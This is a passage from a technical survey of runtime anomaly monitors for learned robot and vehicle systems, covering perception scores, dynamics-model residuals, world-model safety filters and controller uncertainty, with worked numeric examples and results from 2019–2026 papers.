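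The measure fails when normal images form separate clusters. If daytime and night-time runway images form two clusters, the average lies in the empty space between them, and an image that falls there gets a score near zero although nothing like it occurred in training. Engineers can fit a separate average for each class of a classifier, but they can't do this for a network that estimates an offset in metres, because it has no classes.

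A box monitor stores the smallest value mᵢ and the largest value Mᵢ of each feature i in the reference images, and raises an alarm if any φᵢ(z) lies outside [mᵢ, Mᵢ]. *Outside the Box* (2019) introduced the method for image classifiers and found that it takes little computation to run. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) also uses boxes because they are easy to store and quick to check, although other shapes can fit the features more closely.

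One box is often too large. In the two-feature example, a box from −3 to 3 on each side accepts both (2, 2) and (2, −2), and a single unusual training image can permanently widen a side. *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation* (2022) defines a monitor with k smaller boxes, which accepts an image only if its features lie in at least one of them. The boxes have a margin so that tiny deviations do not cause false alarms. A monitor can also reduce false alarms by letting a few features, for example two, fall outside their ranges, as *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes.

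All feature scores depend on what the network extracted from the image, and better geometry in feature space cannot remove this weakness. If a detector fails to respond to a pedestrian in dark clothing, its features may be almost the same as for an empty road, so the image may get a normal score.

### Scores from the network's uncertainty

A classifier gives each class a raw score aᵢ and converts the scores into numbers that add up to one, using the softmax function:

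pᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / Σ exp(aⱼ)

The simplest anomaly score is 1 − max pᵢ, one minus the softmax confidence in the chosen class. It needs no extra data and almost no extra computation. But softmax only compares the known classes with one another. If a network trained on cars, buses and lorries is shown a horse and gives raw scores of 8, 2 and 0, its confidence in "car" is still 99.7%.

For models that estimate a number, engineers can train the network to output a standard deviation σ along with its estimate μ. For a true value y, the usual training penalty is

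½ ((y − μ) / σ)² + ln σ

A large error is penalised less if σ is large, but a large σ adds a penalty of its own, so the total is lowest when σ matches the typical error. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) used such a penalty in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*. Their network locates the four corners of a runway in an image, with a typical σ of about one pixel. On validation images, the stated uncertainty was only about 20% too small. They warn that it is this accurate only for images on which the network generalises well. On unfamiliar images, the network can be badly wrong and still give a small σ.

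An ensemble is a set of M networks trained for the same task. The score is the variance of their estimates around the average x̄:

s² = (1/M) Σ (x̂ₘ − x̄)²

In *MarMot*, one baseline monitor runs ten driving networks with different initial weights and data splits, and uses the standard deviation of their outputs as its anomaly score. Monte Carlo dropout, a substitute that needs less computation, runs one network several times with random parts of it switched off.

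An ensemble can agree on a wrong answer because variance measures disagreement, and disagreement is only part of the error. If the true value is x, the average squared error of the members is

(1/M) Σ (x̂ₘ − x)² = s² + (x̄ − x)²

The monitor can compute s² but not the second term, which contains the error that all the members share. Suppose five networks put the taxiing aircraft at 2.9, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.1 metres from the centreline when its true distance is 1.0 metre. The standard deviation is 0.06 metres, but the shared error is 2 metres.

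Shared errors are likely because the ensemble members usually have the same design and learn from the same images and labels. If no training image contained a bright repair seam beside a faded centreline, all five may follow the seam. Using different designs or training data makes their errors more independent. Running ten networks also takes about ten times the computing power of running one, which a small vehicle may not have.

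*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) compared uncertainty scores from ensembles and dropout with two earlier monitors, SelfOracle and one that tracks which parts of the image the network attends to. In more than 70 simulations with over 250 failures, the uncertainty scores detected 6–15% more failures and gave several seconds' warning of most of them. The networks in this test turned images directly into driving commands, so every image produced an output that the ensemble members could disagree on.

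*Towards Defensive Autonomous Driving* (2021) found that a network's uncertainty was better at detecting unstable driving and failures to stay in lane, while reconstruction error was better at detecting near-collisions and dangerous lane changes, where the surroundings looked unusual.

### Detecting missed objects

A detector that misses a pedestrian outputs nothing for that pedestrian, so a monitor has no confidence score to check. Two comparisons from 2026 show how much this matters.

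In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) monitored CenterPoint, a network that finds road users in lidar (laser-scanner) data, on the public driving dataset nuScenes. A frame counted as an error if the detector missed any road user within 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side, which happened in 15% of the 6,019 test frames. They ranked the scores by AUROC, the probability that a random frame with an error scores higher than a random frame without one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The last column gives the share of error-free frames that would set off an alarm if the threshold were low enough to catch 95% of the errors.

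| Score | AUROC | False alarms at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Low detector confidence | 0.436 | 96% |
| Low confidence, averaged over four frames | 0.423 | 96% |
| Distance to the 50 nearest error-free training frames, by features | 0.617 | 87% |
| Network trained to predict misses from features, one frame | 0.686 | 82% |
| The same, four frames | 0.704 | 76% |

The confidence score, taken from the detector's most confident detection in each frame, did worse than guessing at identifying frames with misses. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that this is because such frames tend to contain more objects, and the detector is usually very sure about at least one of them. The best monitor, TRIM, summarises the features of two layers in each frame and passes four successive summaries to a small network trained on labelled misses. Per 1,000 frames, it would catch 145 of 153 errors but raise 643 false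 alarms, so Yatbaz and colleagues propose it as one lightweight signal among several.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) found a far larger gap between monitors that use feature distance and those trained on failures. The YOLOv8 detector looked for people in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and an image counted as unsafe if the detector missed anyone. Three feature scores that learned only from safe images reached an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.54, barely better than guessing. The paper's own monitor, trained on images labelled safe or unsafe, reached 0.93.

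That monitor compares two descriptions of the image: e₁, derived mainly from the detector's features, and e₂, derived from DINO, a general-purpose vision network. The score depends on the angle between them:

cos(e₁, e₂) = (e₁ · e₂) / (‖e₁‖ ‖e₂‖)

Training makes the descriptions similar for safe images and different for unsafe ones. With the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% in all images.

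The angle contributed little. When Zimmermann and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary classifier that used the same features and labels, the figure was still 83.7%. A classifier with labels but only the DINO features reached 69.1%. Most of the improvement therefore came from combining the detector's own features with a record of its failures. Compiling this record requires labelled images and must be repeated for each new detector.

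The advantage also shrank on unfamiliar images. On six sets that included cartoons, sketches and bad weather, the monitor's average AUROC fell to 0.80, while the best feature distance rose to 0.69. In the weather images, the share of people found rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%. Part of the 0.93 may also come from recognising crowds, since a photograph of thirty people is much more likely to contain a miss than a photograph of one.

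### Scores from agreement with other information

A second source of information can reveal objects or errors that can't be detected from the network alone. Rahman and colleagues describe several such checks. One compares detections from two cameras to find objects that only one detected. Another tracks objects over time and treats a sudden disappearance as a possible missed detection. A third uses lidar to find the edges of the road and compares them with the area that a segmentation network, which labels every pixel, marked as road in the camera image.

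For two estimates a and b of the same quantity, the standard score is the squared normalised difference:

s = (a − b)² / σ²

where σ is the standard deviation of a − b when both sources work properly. The taxiing aircraft shows how it works, with illustrative numbers. The camera network puts the aircraft 1.0 metre from the centreline. Odometry, which adds up the movement measured by the wheels and a heading sensor since a known starting point, predicts 0.2 metres. If the camera's usual error has a standard deviation of 0.20 metres and the odometry's is 0.15 metres, and the two errors are independent, then σ = √(0.20² + 0.15²) = 0.25 metres. The score is

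s = (1.0 − 0.2)² / 0.25² = 0.64 / 0.0625 = 10.24

The estimates are 3.2 standard deviations apart. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a gap this large occurs by chance about once in 730 frames, so something is probably wrong.

Swapping a and b gives the same score, so the score can't be used to identify which source is wrong. The error may be in the odometry. A heading error of one degree would be enough to explain the gap, because it adds 0.87 metres of sideways drift over 50 metres, which the aircraft covers in ten seconds. Identifying the faulty source requires more evidence, such as a third sensor.

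The value of σ may also be wrong. If σ were really 0.5 metres, the score would be an unremarkable 2.56. Vision systems that feed a navigation filter have the same problem. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) treats well-calibrated uncertainty for every visual position as a functional requirement for these systems, because the filter combines that position with other measurements.

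A low score does not prove that both estimates are right. If the odometry had taken its starting point from the camera while the camera was reading 2 metres too high, both estimates would be 2 metres too high and would still agree.

#### Lidar and motion checks for a car

Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving*, combined a check against another sensor with a check against the laws of motion. For the first, they divide the area around the car into square cells and use lidar to estimate the probability P that each cell is occupied. The check has two parts:

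- For each object that perception reports, take the highest P among the cells the object covers. If it is below 0.8, the object is probably not there.
- For each cell that no reported object covers, take P itself. If it is above 0.8, perception has probably missed something.

The motion check predicts each object's next position from its measured speed and heading. It raises an alarm if the reported position differs from the prediction by more than the combined error margins, or if the object would have had to accelerate or brake harder than 7 m/s². Both checks rely only on physical limits and sensor accuracy, so they need no training data.

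Buerkle and colleagues took the true list of objects from a driving simulator and added errors to it. The checks differed sharply in which errors they could detect:

| Error added | Lidar check | Motion check |
|---|---|---|
| Constant position error | Reliable from 0.4 m with 0.2 m cells, or 0.7 m with 0.5 m cells | Not detected |
| Occasional jump in position | Similar, but only about 90% caught at a busy junction | Over 95% caught above 0.4 m |
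| Constant speed error | Not detected | Reliable above 6 m/s |
| Occasional jump in speed | Not detected | Reliable above 2 m/s |

Only the lidar check can detect an object that is always 2 metres out of place, because the object still moves plausibly. Speed errors require the motion check, since a lidar snapshot contains no speeds. Buerkle and colleagues considered position errors of about 1 metre and speed errors of about 3 m/s dangerous. Together, the two checks cover all dangerous errors except constant speed errors between 3 and 6 m/s. The position results were similar with real lidar data. Because the errors were artificial, the experiment shows which errors the checks can detect, but not how often a trained detector makes each kind.

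#### Checking an image against a known shape

Consistency checks can also work within a single image if the vehicle knows the shape of what it is looking at. Valentin and colleagues adapted a method that satellite-navigation receivers use to find faulty satellite signals. Their monitor takes four steps:

1. The network predicts the pixel positions of the four runway corners, with a standard deviation for each coordinate.
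2. A solver finds the aircraft position and orientation that fit the predictions best, using the surveyed locations of the corners.
3. The program calculates where the corners would appear in the image from that position.
4. The score is the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and calculated coordinates, each divided by its standard deviation.

The runway's four corners give eight coordinates. The solver needs six to calculate three values for position and three for orientation, which leaves two for the check. Without a fault, the score follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom and a mean of 2. In one case, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No aircraft position fits both the correct near corners and the wrong far ones, so the score rose above the threshold. When Valentin and colleagues introduced the same error into all their validation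 images, the scores separated clearly from the normal ones.

The check fails when the corner errors are consistent with a different aircraft pose. If the network shifts the whole runway 20 pixels to the left, the corners almost perfectly match the view from an aircraft pointing slightly further right. The solver then returns that wrong orientation, and the score stays low.

Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, calculate how much damage such hidden errors can do. Let f be the error in the eight coordinates, scaled by their standard deviations, and let H be the matrix that describes how the scaled coordinates change when the aircraft moves or turns. With H† as the pseudo-inverse of H, which the solver uses to turn coordinates back into a position and orientation, the error splits into two parts:

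f = HH†f + (I − HH†)f

The part HH†f shifts the solver's position estimate without affecting the score, which reflects only (I − HH†)f. For each possible faulty corner, Bruvik and colleagues find the direction of error that shifts the position most relative to its effect on the score, and then the largest error in that direction that the check could miss. Adding a margin for ordinary noise to the resulting position shift gives the protection level, a bound on the position error that holds with a stated probability even if the check has missed a fault. If the protection level exceeds the largest error that the landing can tolerate, the system declares itself unavailable and the crew relies on other instruments.

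The method can cover simultaneous faults in at most n − m/2 corners, where n is the number of corners and m is the number of unknowns. With four corners and six unknowns, the limit is one corner. Misreading one end of the runway moves two corners at once, which exceeds this limit. The check caught the 184-metre example, but there is no bound for two-corner faults in general. If another instrument supplies the orientation, m falls to three and the limit rises to two corners.

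The bound also depends on how often the network misplaces a corner. Satellite operators have years of records on faulty signals, but nobody has comparable records for neural networks, so Bruvik and colleagues assume a fault rate and treat errors at different corners as independent. Glare or fog over the runway could affect all four corners together, and the bound would then understate the risk.

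## Anomaly scores for learned dynamics models

A learned dynamics model predicts a vehicle's next state from its current state and the command. Engineers use such models in two ways, and what a wrong prediction means depends on the use.

When a planner uses the model to compare possible actions, the monitor has to check the model. Even small errors can matter, because the planner searches for the action with the best predicted outcome. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to training by trial and error, warns that this search can find and exploit places where the model is wrong. If a model wrongly predicts that a car can take a wet bend at full speed, a planner that minimizes travel time will choose full speed.

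A monitor can use a dynamics model to check the robot. The model has learned what normal motion looks like, and the monitor treats motion that differs from this as suspect. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) describes such a detector for two-armed robots that handle cables in data centres. The model was trained on good runs, and its uncertainty was higher on inputs from failures.

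A delivery robot carrying an unusually heavy parcel may accelerate more slowly than its dynamics model predicts. A planner that uses the model now has an outdated model, while an anomaly detector that uses it would classify the robot as abnormal. Detection is easier because the model only needs to predict what the robot does under its usual controller, whereas a planner's model must also predict the effects of actions the robot has never tried. A model's success at detecting anomalies is therefore weak evidence that it is safe to use for planning.

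### The gap between prediction and observation

The basic score is the squared normalised difference again, this time between the predicted next state x̂′ and y, the next state that the robot then observes:

- the residual: r = y − x̂′
- the score: s = r² / σ²

Here σ is the residual's expected spread when everything works.

Suppose the taxiing aircraft's nose points 4 degrees away from the centreline and it rolls at 5 m/s without steering. The predicted sideways drift in one second is 5 × sin 4° = 0.35 metres, but the aircraft drifts 0.60 metres. If σ is 0.08 metres, then

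s = (0.60 − 0.35)² / 0.08² = 9.8

This test long predates learned models. A Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking a state from noisy measurements, predicts each measurement before it arrives. The squared difference between the prediction and the measurement, divided by the expected variance of that difference, is called the normalised innovation squared. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) points out that a robot can compute this score in operation, because it needs only the measurements, not the true state.

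If the residual follows a normal distribution with spread σ, the score follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. *On the optimality of Kalman Filter for Fault Detection* (2023) describes how classical fault detection uses that distribution to set the threshold for an acceptable false-alarm rate. For a rate of 1%, the threshold is 6.63. The aircraft's score of 9.8 exceeds it, and a score that large would occur by chance about once in 560 checks. For a state of n numbers, the score becomes rᵀS⁻¹r, where S is the covariance matrix of the residual, and the distribution has n degrees of freedom.

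Many learned dynamics models output a spread σ along with each prediction. Engineers train them with the penalty described for perception networks, the negative log-likelihood of the real outcome without its constant term. In terms of the anomaly score s, this penalty equals ½ s + ln σ.

The negative log-likelihood and s rank cases identically when σ is fixed, but they can differ when the model predicts σ. On loose gravel, for example, a model might predict a spread of 1 metre. The same 0.25-metre gap would then give s = 0.06, which looks normal. The negative log-likelihood would still be higher than for an accurate prediction on tarmac, because of the ln σ term. A monitor that uses s alone therefore gives little weight to errors wherever the model predicts a large spread.

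Scaling the prediction error by the spread does not always help. *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, 2026) scored short sequences of proposed states and actions by how far they disagreed with a learned model. The data were 700 normal sequences from a simulated pushing task and 5,250 artificially disturbed ones. The plain prediction error separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.972 for the spread-scaled version.

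The chi-squared limit also assumes that disturbances are normally distributed and uncorrelated over time, which is often untrue for vehicles. A steady crosswind, for instance, pushes every residual in the same direction for minutes. *Model-Based Detection of Anomalous Events in Submarine Cables* (2026) recommends setting the threshold from recorded data when either assumption fails. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) shows that if tracking software discards measurements that look implausible, the usual consistency check is invalid for those that remain. A monitor should therefore compute its score before the software discards anything.

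Some faults don't affect the residual until the robot acts in a way that exposes them. In a linear system, a fault adds a term to the Kalman filter's residual, and *Input design for maximizing statistical detection of parametric faults* (2026) shows that the size of this term depends on past commands. A weak steering motor, for example, has no effect on the residual while the aircraft rolls straight ahead.

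### How perception errors raise the residual

A robot rarely observes its true state. Both the starting point of the prediction and the value y come from perception, so the residual contains perception errors too. Let e be the error in the first state estimate and e′ the error in the next one. For small errors,

r ≈ [f(x, u) − f̂(x, u)] + e′ − A e

where A describes how the model's prediction changes with its starting state. Only the term in square brackets is the dynamics model's own error.

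For the aircraft's sideways position over one second, this becomes

r ≈ model error + (change in the offset error) − 0.087 × (heading error in degrees)

The residual alone cannot identify the faulty component. The unexplained 0.25 metres could come from a tyre that slips sideways, a camera network whose offset estimate jumps by 0.25 metres, or one that estimates the heading as 4 degrees when it is 6.9. A constant error of 2 metres in the offset estimate cancels out, so it does not affect the residual.

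Ordinary perception noise also makes the monitor less sensitive, because it increases σ. If each offset estimate has a standard deviation of 0.05 metres and the motion model adds 0.04 metres, σ is √(0.05² + 0.05² + 0.04²) = 0.08 metres. With noise of 0.15 metres per estimate, σ would be 0.22 metres and the aircraft's score would fall from 9.8 to 1.3.

Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, measured this effect on a real robotic crane. Five people operated the crane in 240 runs, 160 of which included a weakened motor or a collision with the load. The researchers estimated the crane's state once with motion-capture cameras and motor sensors, and once with ordinary cameras alone. They left out runs in which perception failed outright. The table gives average precision, which is higher when a monitor catches more faults with fewer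 false alarms. A random signal scores 0.17.

| Monitor | Motion capture | Cameras only |
|---|---|---|
| Physics simulator, residual only | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Recurrent network, residual only | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Transformer network, residual only | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| AWARE with a transformer | 0.93 | 0.77 |

The residual-only monitors lost 44% of their average precision on the noisier estimates. AWARE lost much less because it has a second score. A separate network estimates properties such as motor strength from the last 64 time steps (3.2 seconds), and the score measures how far this estimate has moved from its normal value. This score was better than the residual at finding moderately weakened motors but worse at finding collisions and severe motor faults. The network's estimate takes about four seconds to settle after a fault, which would be slow for a car.

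In AWARE, Beddow and colleagues compute the residual with motor strength fixed at its normal value, because an adaptive model that updates its estimate of motor strength will soon predict a weak motor's motion correctly, and the residual will shrink although the fault remains. With this fixed value, harmless changes in operating conditions, such as new terrain under a mobile robot, may cause false alarms.

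### RAPT, a monitor for a humanoid robot

*RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent test of a learned detector. The monitor runs alongside the trained controller of a Unitree G1 humanoid and checks the robot's body-sensor readings 50 times a second. Each check takes about 1.6 of the 20 milliseconds available.

RAPT learns from simulated normal runs. A recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier readings, compresses the recent history and outputs an expected value and a spread for every sensor channel. The anomaly score ℓᵢ for channel i is the negative log-likelihood of its actual reading. Two tests, which Munn and colleagues call gates, can each raise the alarm:

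- the local gate, if ℓᵢ > τᵢ + 5σᵢ for any channel i
- the global gate, if the average of all ℓᵢ exceeds τ + 3σ

In both gates, τ is the highest value in a set of normal calibration runs, and σ is the spread of the values in those runs. An optional third test raises the alarm when a reading leaves its normal range.

RAPT tests the model when its thresholds are calibrated in simulation, because it then reveals differences between the simulator and the real robot. If the thresholds instead come from a few minutes of normal operation on the real robot, RAPT ignores those constant differences and detects new faults.

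Only one variant of RAPT is strictly a dynamics model. It predicts the next reading from the previous reading and action, and it performed best for walking at a commanded speed. For the other three tasks, two dances and a throw, the researchers preferred a variant that reconstructs the current reading. Most of the RAPT results therefore concern models of normal behaviour and provide little evidence about whether a planner could trust a model's predictions.

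Munn and colleagues injected 15 kinds of fault in simulation, including sensor, motor and communication faults, changes to the physics, and wrong starting positions. They set every monitor's threshold so that 0.5% of normal runs caused a false alarm. RAPT caught 72% of the faulty runs on average, compared with 38% for the best alternative.

The real-robot experiment used three one-minute runs to calibrate RAPT and 78 others to test it. Of the 78, 15 were normal and 63 included a deliberate problem such as a push, an extra load, a motor failure or delayed signals. RAPT was compared with three general-purpose detectors: Deep SVDD, which measures distance from a centre in feature space; Isolation Forest, which looks for readings that random splits quickly separate from the rest; and LSTM-VAE, a recurrent autoencoder.

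| Monitor | Faulty runs caught (of 63) | False alarms (of 15 normal runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 18 | 9 |
| Isolation Forest | 16 | 2 |
| LSTM-VAE | 18 | 2 |
| RAPT | 54 | 1 |
| RAPT with range test | 56 | 1 |

The detection rate with the range test is 89%, far above the alternatives. That rate is for this mix of staged faults on one robot, and faults in service may be subtler. The false-alarm rate is much less certain, because one alarm in 15 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 32%. The alarm came in a deliberately difficult ten-minute run.

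Munn and colleagues also trained 48 versions of the model to find out which design choices mattered. The largest gain, 14.3%, came from judging the robot by its worst channel instead of the average. Scoring by likelihood gave a gain of 10.3%, and the network's memory gave 8.5%.

Averaging does badly because it dilutes a fault that shows up in only one channel. If a robot has 100 channels that normally score about 1, and a failing knee motor raises one of them to 20, the average rises only from 1 to 1.19. Taking the maximum makes false alarms more likely, because any channel can trigger one. If 100 independent channels each had a 1% false-alarm rate, 63% of checks during normal operation would raise an alarm. RAPT avoids this by setting each threshold well above the highest score in normal runs.

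The maximum works less well when it mixes different kinds of measurement. In Or's pushing task, a maximum over several different kinds of signal had an AUROC of 0.957, lower than that of the plain prediction error. That task tracked only a pusher's position on a plane, so there were few channels in which a local fault could go unnoticed.

### Scores available before the robot acts

A monitor can compute a residual only after the robot has acted and the outcome has been observed. A planner that compares a hundred possible actions therefore needs another way to score each one before choosing.

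The usual anomaly score is the variance among the next states that an ensemble of dynamics models predicts. Perception monitors also use ensemble variance.

Engineers have to separate disagreement between models from ordinary randomness. Suppose two models predict drifts of 0.3 and 0.5 metres on one road, each with a standard deviation of 0.05 metres. On another road, both predict 0.4 metres with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The total variances are similar, at 0.0125 and 0.0100 square metres, but the models lack data only on the first road. *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure* (2026) separates the two parts by using the average of the models' own variances to measure noise and the variance between their predictions to measure missing knowledge.

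Another score available in advance is how far the planned state and action are from the training data. The comparison must include the action because a learned model often predicts a familiar-looking state for an unfamiliar action. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested this in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* with a simulated car whose training data contained no unsafe states. A density estimate that used only the predicted state recognised 56% of the unsafe states, and one that also used the action recognised 87%. Two measures based on an ensemble's predictions recognised 95% and 97%.

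These scores work when the action or state is new, but they can fail when the world changes and the inputs still look familiar. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested this with a world model for a simulated task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. A fixed vision network turns each image into a latent state, a list of numbers that summarises the scene, and three separately trained predictors forecast the next latent state. The test used 200 pairs of simulations, with each pair identical until something was changed in one of the two. The table shows how much each quantity changed.

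| Change | Error in block position | Residual | Ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | ×2.79 | ×2.08 | ×0.77 |
| Higher friction | ×1.45 | ×1.30 | ×1.07 |
| Sudden shove, at the moment it happens | ×11.2 | ×5.08 | ×1.00 |

On the slippery floor, the predictions became nearly three times worse, but the ensemble members disagreed less. A disagreement threshold that flagged 5% of unchanged runs flagged only 2% of the slippery ones. New lighting, which did not affect the block's motion, raised disagreement by 13%, more than any physical change did.

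Training did little to make the predictors learn about friction, because every run used the same value. Khan and Šiljak then replaced the earlier images in each input with copies of the current one, which removed all evidence of the block's motion. The prediction error changed by a few percent at most, so the predictors had barely used that evidence. Adding more predictors of the same kind would not help. Khan and Šiljak suggest using models that infer properties such as friction from recent motion, much as AWARE does for motor strength.

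The test covered one simulated task, and the three predictors were trained for only about 5% as many steps as the published model. But a second experiment, in *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026), supports the result. It used a different type of world model and a car that moved 1.5 times faster than expected inside a slippery zone. The ensemble score was no higher inside the zone than outside it, but the residual rose sharply as the car entered.

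Disagreement also becomes less informative over long predictions. In Khan and Šiljak's normal runs, its rank correlation with the true error (1 is a perfect match, 0 is none) was 0.56 one step ahead and 0.22 after 15 steps. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found one possible reason in a widely used family of world models. Long predictions drifted towards situations common in training, where the models agreed, even as the predictions became less accurate. Khan and Šiljak did not see that drift in their model. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), the correlation was 0.68 for actions typical of the task but only 0.03 for random ones.

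A planner can use disagreement to reject unfamiliar actions, but it also needs the residual to find out that the floor has become slippery.

### Safety filters built on world models

A safety filter applies a switching rule like that of the Simplex architecture to each proposed action. For robots that work from camera images, recent filters predict the result of the action in the latent space of a world model. They learn a safety value V(z) for each latent state z, which is negative if no actions can prevent failure. The robot carries out the proposed action only if V(ẑ′) > δ, where ẑ′ is the predicted next latent state and δ is a small margin. The rule fails if the prediction is wrong. In one of Seo and colleagues' examples, a car drives into an area missing from the training data, and the model predicts that the car will jump to a safe place.

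The UNISafe filter treats high uncertainty as a kind of failure, so its learned safety value falls before the robot reaches situations in which the models in its ensemble disagree. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly counts leaving the well-modelled region as a failure.

Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on a simulated robot arm that pulls the middle block out of a stack of three. Across 1,000 starting positions, the failure rate was 41% without a filter, 30% with a filter that ignored uncertainty and 20% with UNISafe. Timeouts rose from 1% to 8% of attempts. With an uncertainty measure that mixed disagreement with ordinary noise, the failure rate fell to 18%, but 28% of attempts timed out.

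Cao and Bansal's filter uses the residual instead. It measures the distance between the latent state that the model predicted and the one inferred from the camera image. From recent distances it sets a radius q, and then judges the next action by the worst safety value within that radius:

V̄ = the smallest V(z) for all z with ‖z − ẑ′‖ ≤ q

When the model is accurate, the radius is small and the filter seldom intervenes. As predictions become less accurate, the radius grows and the filter becomes more conservative. In the slippery zone, it steered the car away from an obstacle that the car hit when using the other filters.

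Another 480 tests replayed recorded attempts with different filters on a real arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. With camera images delayed by ten frames, the filter rescued twice as many failing attempts as the best alternative. The arm and tomato had not changed, so the large residual came from a sensing fault. The filter's response was still useful because sensing faults call for caution just as physical changes do.

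UNISafe also rescued many attempts when someone suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, because the movement itself was unfamiliar. In simulation with mismatched models, UNISafe had the fewest failures of all but often stalled, and Cao and Bansal's filter completed more tasks. As they acknowledge, their filter is reactive. It can widen the radius only after at least one prediction has missed, which is too late if the first bad prediction comes just before a collision.

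### Error bounds inside the planner

A planner can also allow for model error from the start, by keeping a margin around every predicted state. Suppose the aircraft's sideways position can drift from the prediction by up to 0.24 metres each second. Without correction, the error after five seconds could reach 5 × 0.24 = 1.2 metres, so the plan must stay within 8.8 metres of the centreline if the runway's edge is at 10 metres. If steering halves the accumulated error every second, the error after five seconds is at most 0.24 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + 1/16) = 0.47 metres, and the plan can go out to 9.5 metres.

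Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, build this reasoning into a planner for learned models. It works in four steps:

1. A second network estimates the likely size and direction of the model's error for each state and command, as a covariance matrix Σ.
2. The planner scores each error ε in a held-out set as √(εᵀΣ⁻¹ε), and gives more weight to errors from states and commands close to the planned ones.
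3. Conformal prediction, which sets limits by ranking held-out errors, gives a bound q. The possible next states then form an ellipsoid around the predicted one.
4. System level synthesis, a control method that optimises the planned path and the corrective steering together, combines the ellipsoids into a tube around the path. The planner keeps the whole tube clear of obstacles.

The robot carries out the first command, adds the error it observes to the held-out set, and plans again.

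The weights make the planner cautious far from its data. A held-out example at distance D from the planned state and command has weight ρᴰ, where ρ is at most 1, and the unknown error at the planned point counts as an infinite score with weight 1. The experiments allowed a 10% chance of error over 15 steps, or 0.67% per step. At that rate, the bound is finite only if the weights of the held-out examples add up to at least 149, so the planner has no usable bound when there is too little relevant data.

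In one test, a simulated car's training data came from two separate strips of ground, and the car had to cross the area between them, where the dynamics were different. An ordinary planner failed in two of ten runs, a version with the same margin in every direction failed in one, and the full method failed in none. With a simulated quadcopter, the full method succeeded in eight of ten runs and the ordinary planner in four. Ten runs are too few to show how large the advantage is. The full method took 222 milliseconds per planning step for the quadcopter, compared with 63 for the ordinary planner.

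The guarantee is weaker in unfamiliar areas. Srinivasan and colleagues subtract a "coverage gap" from the guaranteed probability, and to limit the gap they assume that the model's errors change gradually from one state to the next. A patch of ice with a sharp edge would break this assumption. In another of their car tests, the bound was wrong just after the car entered an unfamiliar area. The errors at first fell outside the ellipsoids and moved inside only as the car collected new data.

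In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) use similar bounds before deployment. They calculate every state the system could reach if each prediction were wrong by up to its conformal limit, and check that all these states are safe. They also train the controller to extend the period for which this check succeeds. The robot does not have to compute bounds while it moves, but the limits come from data collected in advance. It therefore still needs a residual monitor to detect when the limits no longer hold, for example because its tyres have worn or its load has changed.

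## Anomaly scores for learned controllers

A controller can choose a bad command even when the state estimate is right and the dynamics model is accurate. Suppose a robot arm has to put a mug on a shelf, its cameras work, and the mug is in plain view. The controller can still go wrong in three ways:

- It can meet an unfamiliar state. If the mug stood upright in every training example, nothing determines what the controller will do with a mug lying on its side.
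- It can waver between incompatible plans, reaching for the handle, then the rim, then the handle again, until it knocks the mug over.
- It can carry out a wrong plan steadily. The gripper closes beside the mug, and the arm smoothly carries nothing to the shelf.

Most recent research on these failures concerns robot arms. Robotics researchers call a learned controller a policy and usually train it to imitate recordings of people doing the task. Many policies turn camera images directly into commands, so perception and control share one network. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large policy of this kind that also takes an instruction in words.

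Many of these policies are generative, meaning they draw a plan at random from a range of plausible ones. Each plan, or action chunk, lists the next H commands. The robot carries out the first k and then plans again.

### Disagreement and spread

The ensemble variance used for perception also works for controllers. Here the monitor compares the commands uₘ of M policies, all trained on the same examples, with their average ū:

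s = (1/M) Σ ‖uₘ − ū‖²

Disagreement among an ensemble of policies tends to rise in unfamiliar states, where the training examples don't constrain the policies to act alike. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) left ensembles out of their comparison of failure scores because of the computation required, and because a less computationally demanding novelty score had done better in earlier work.

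With a generative policy, a monitor can instead sample several plans from one network and compute their spread, but a large spread does not always mean the policy is uncertain. Suppose a robot has to pass a post, and the monitor compares the robot's sideways position one second ahead in ten sampled plans. In one case, five plans pass 1 metre to the left of the post and five pass 1 metre to the right. In another, the ten positions are spaced evenly from 1 metre left to 1 metre right, so some plans hit the post. The variance is 1.00 in the first case and 0.41 in the second, so the monitor would rate the first case as more uncertain even though all ten of its plans avoid the post.

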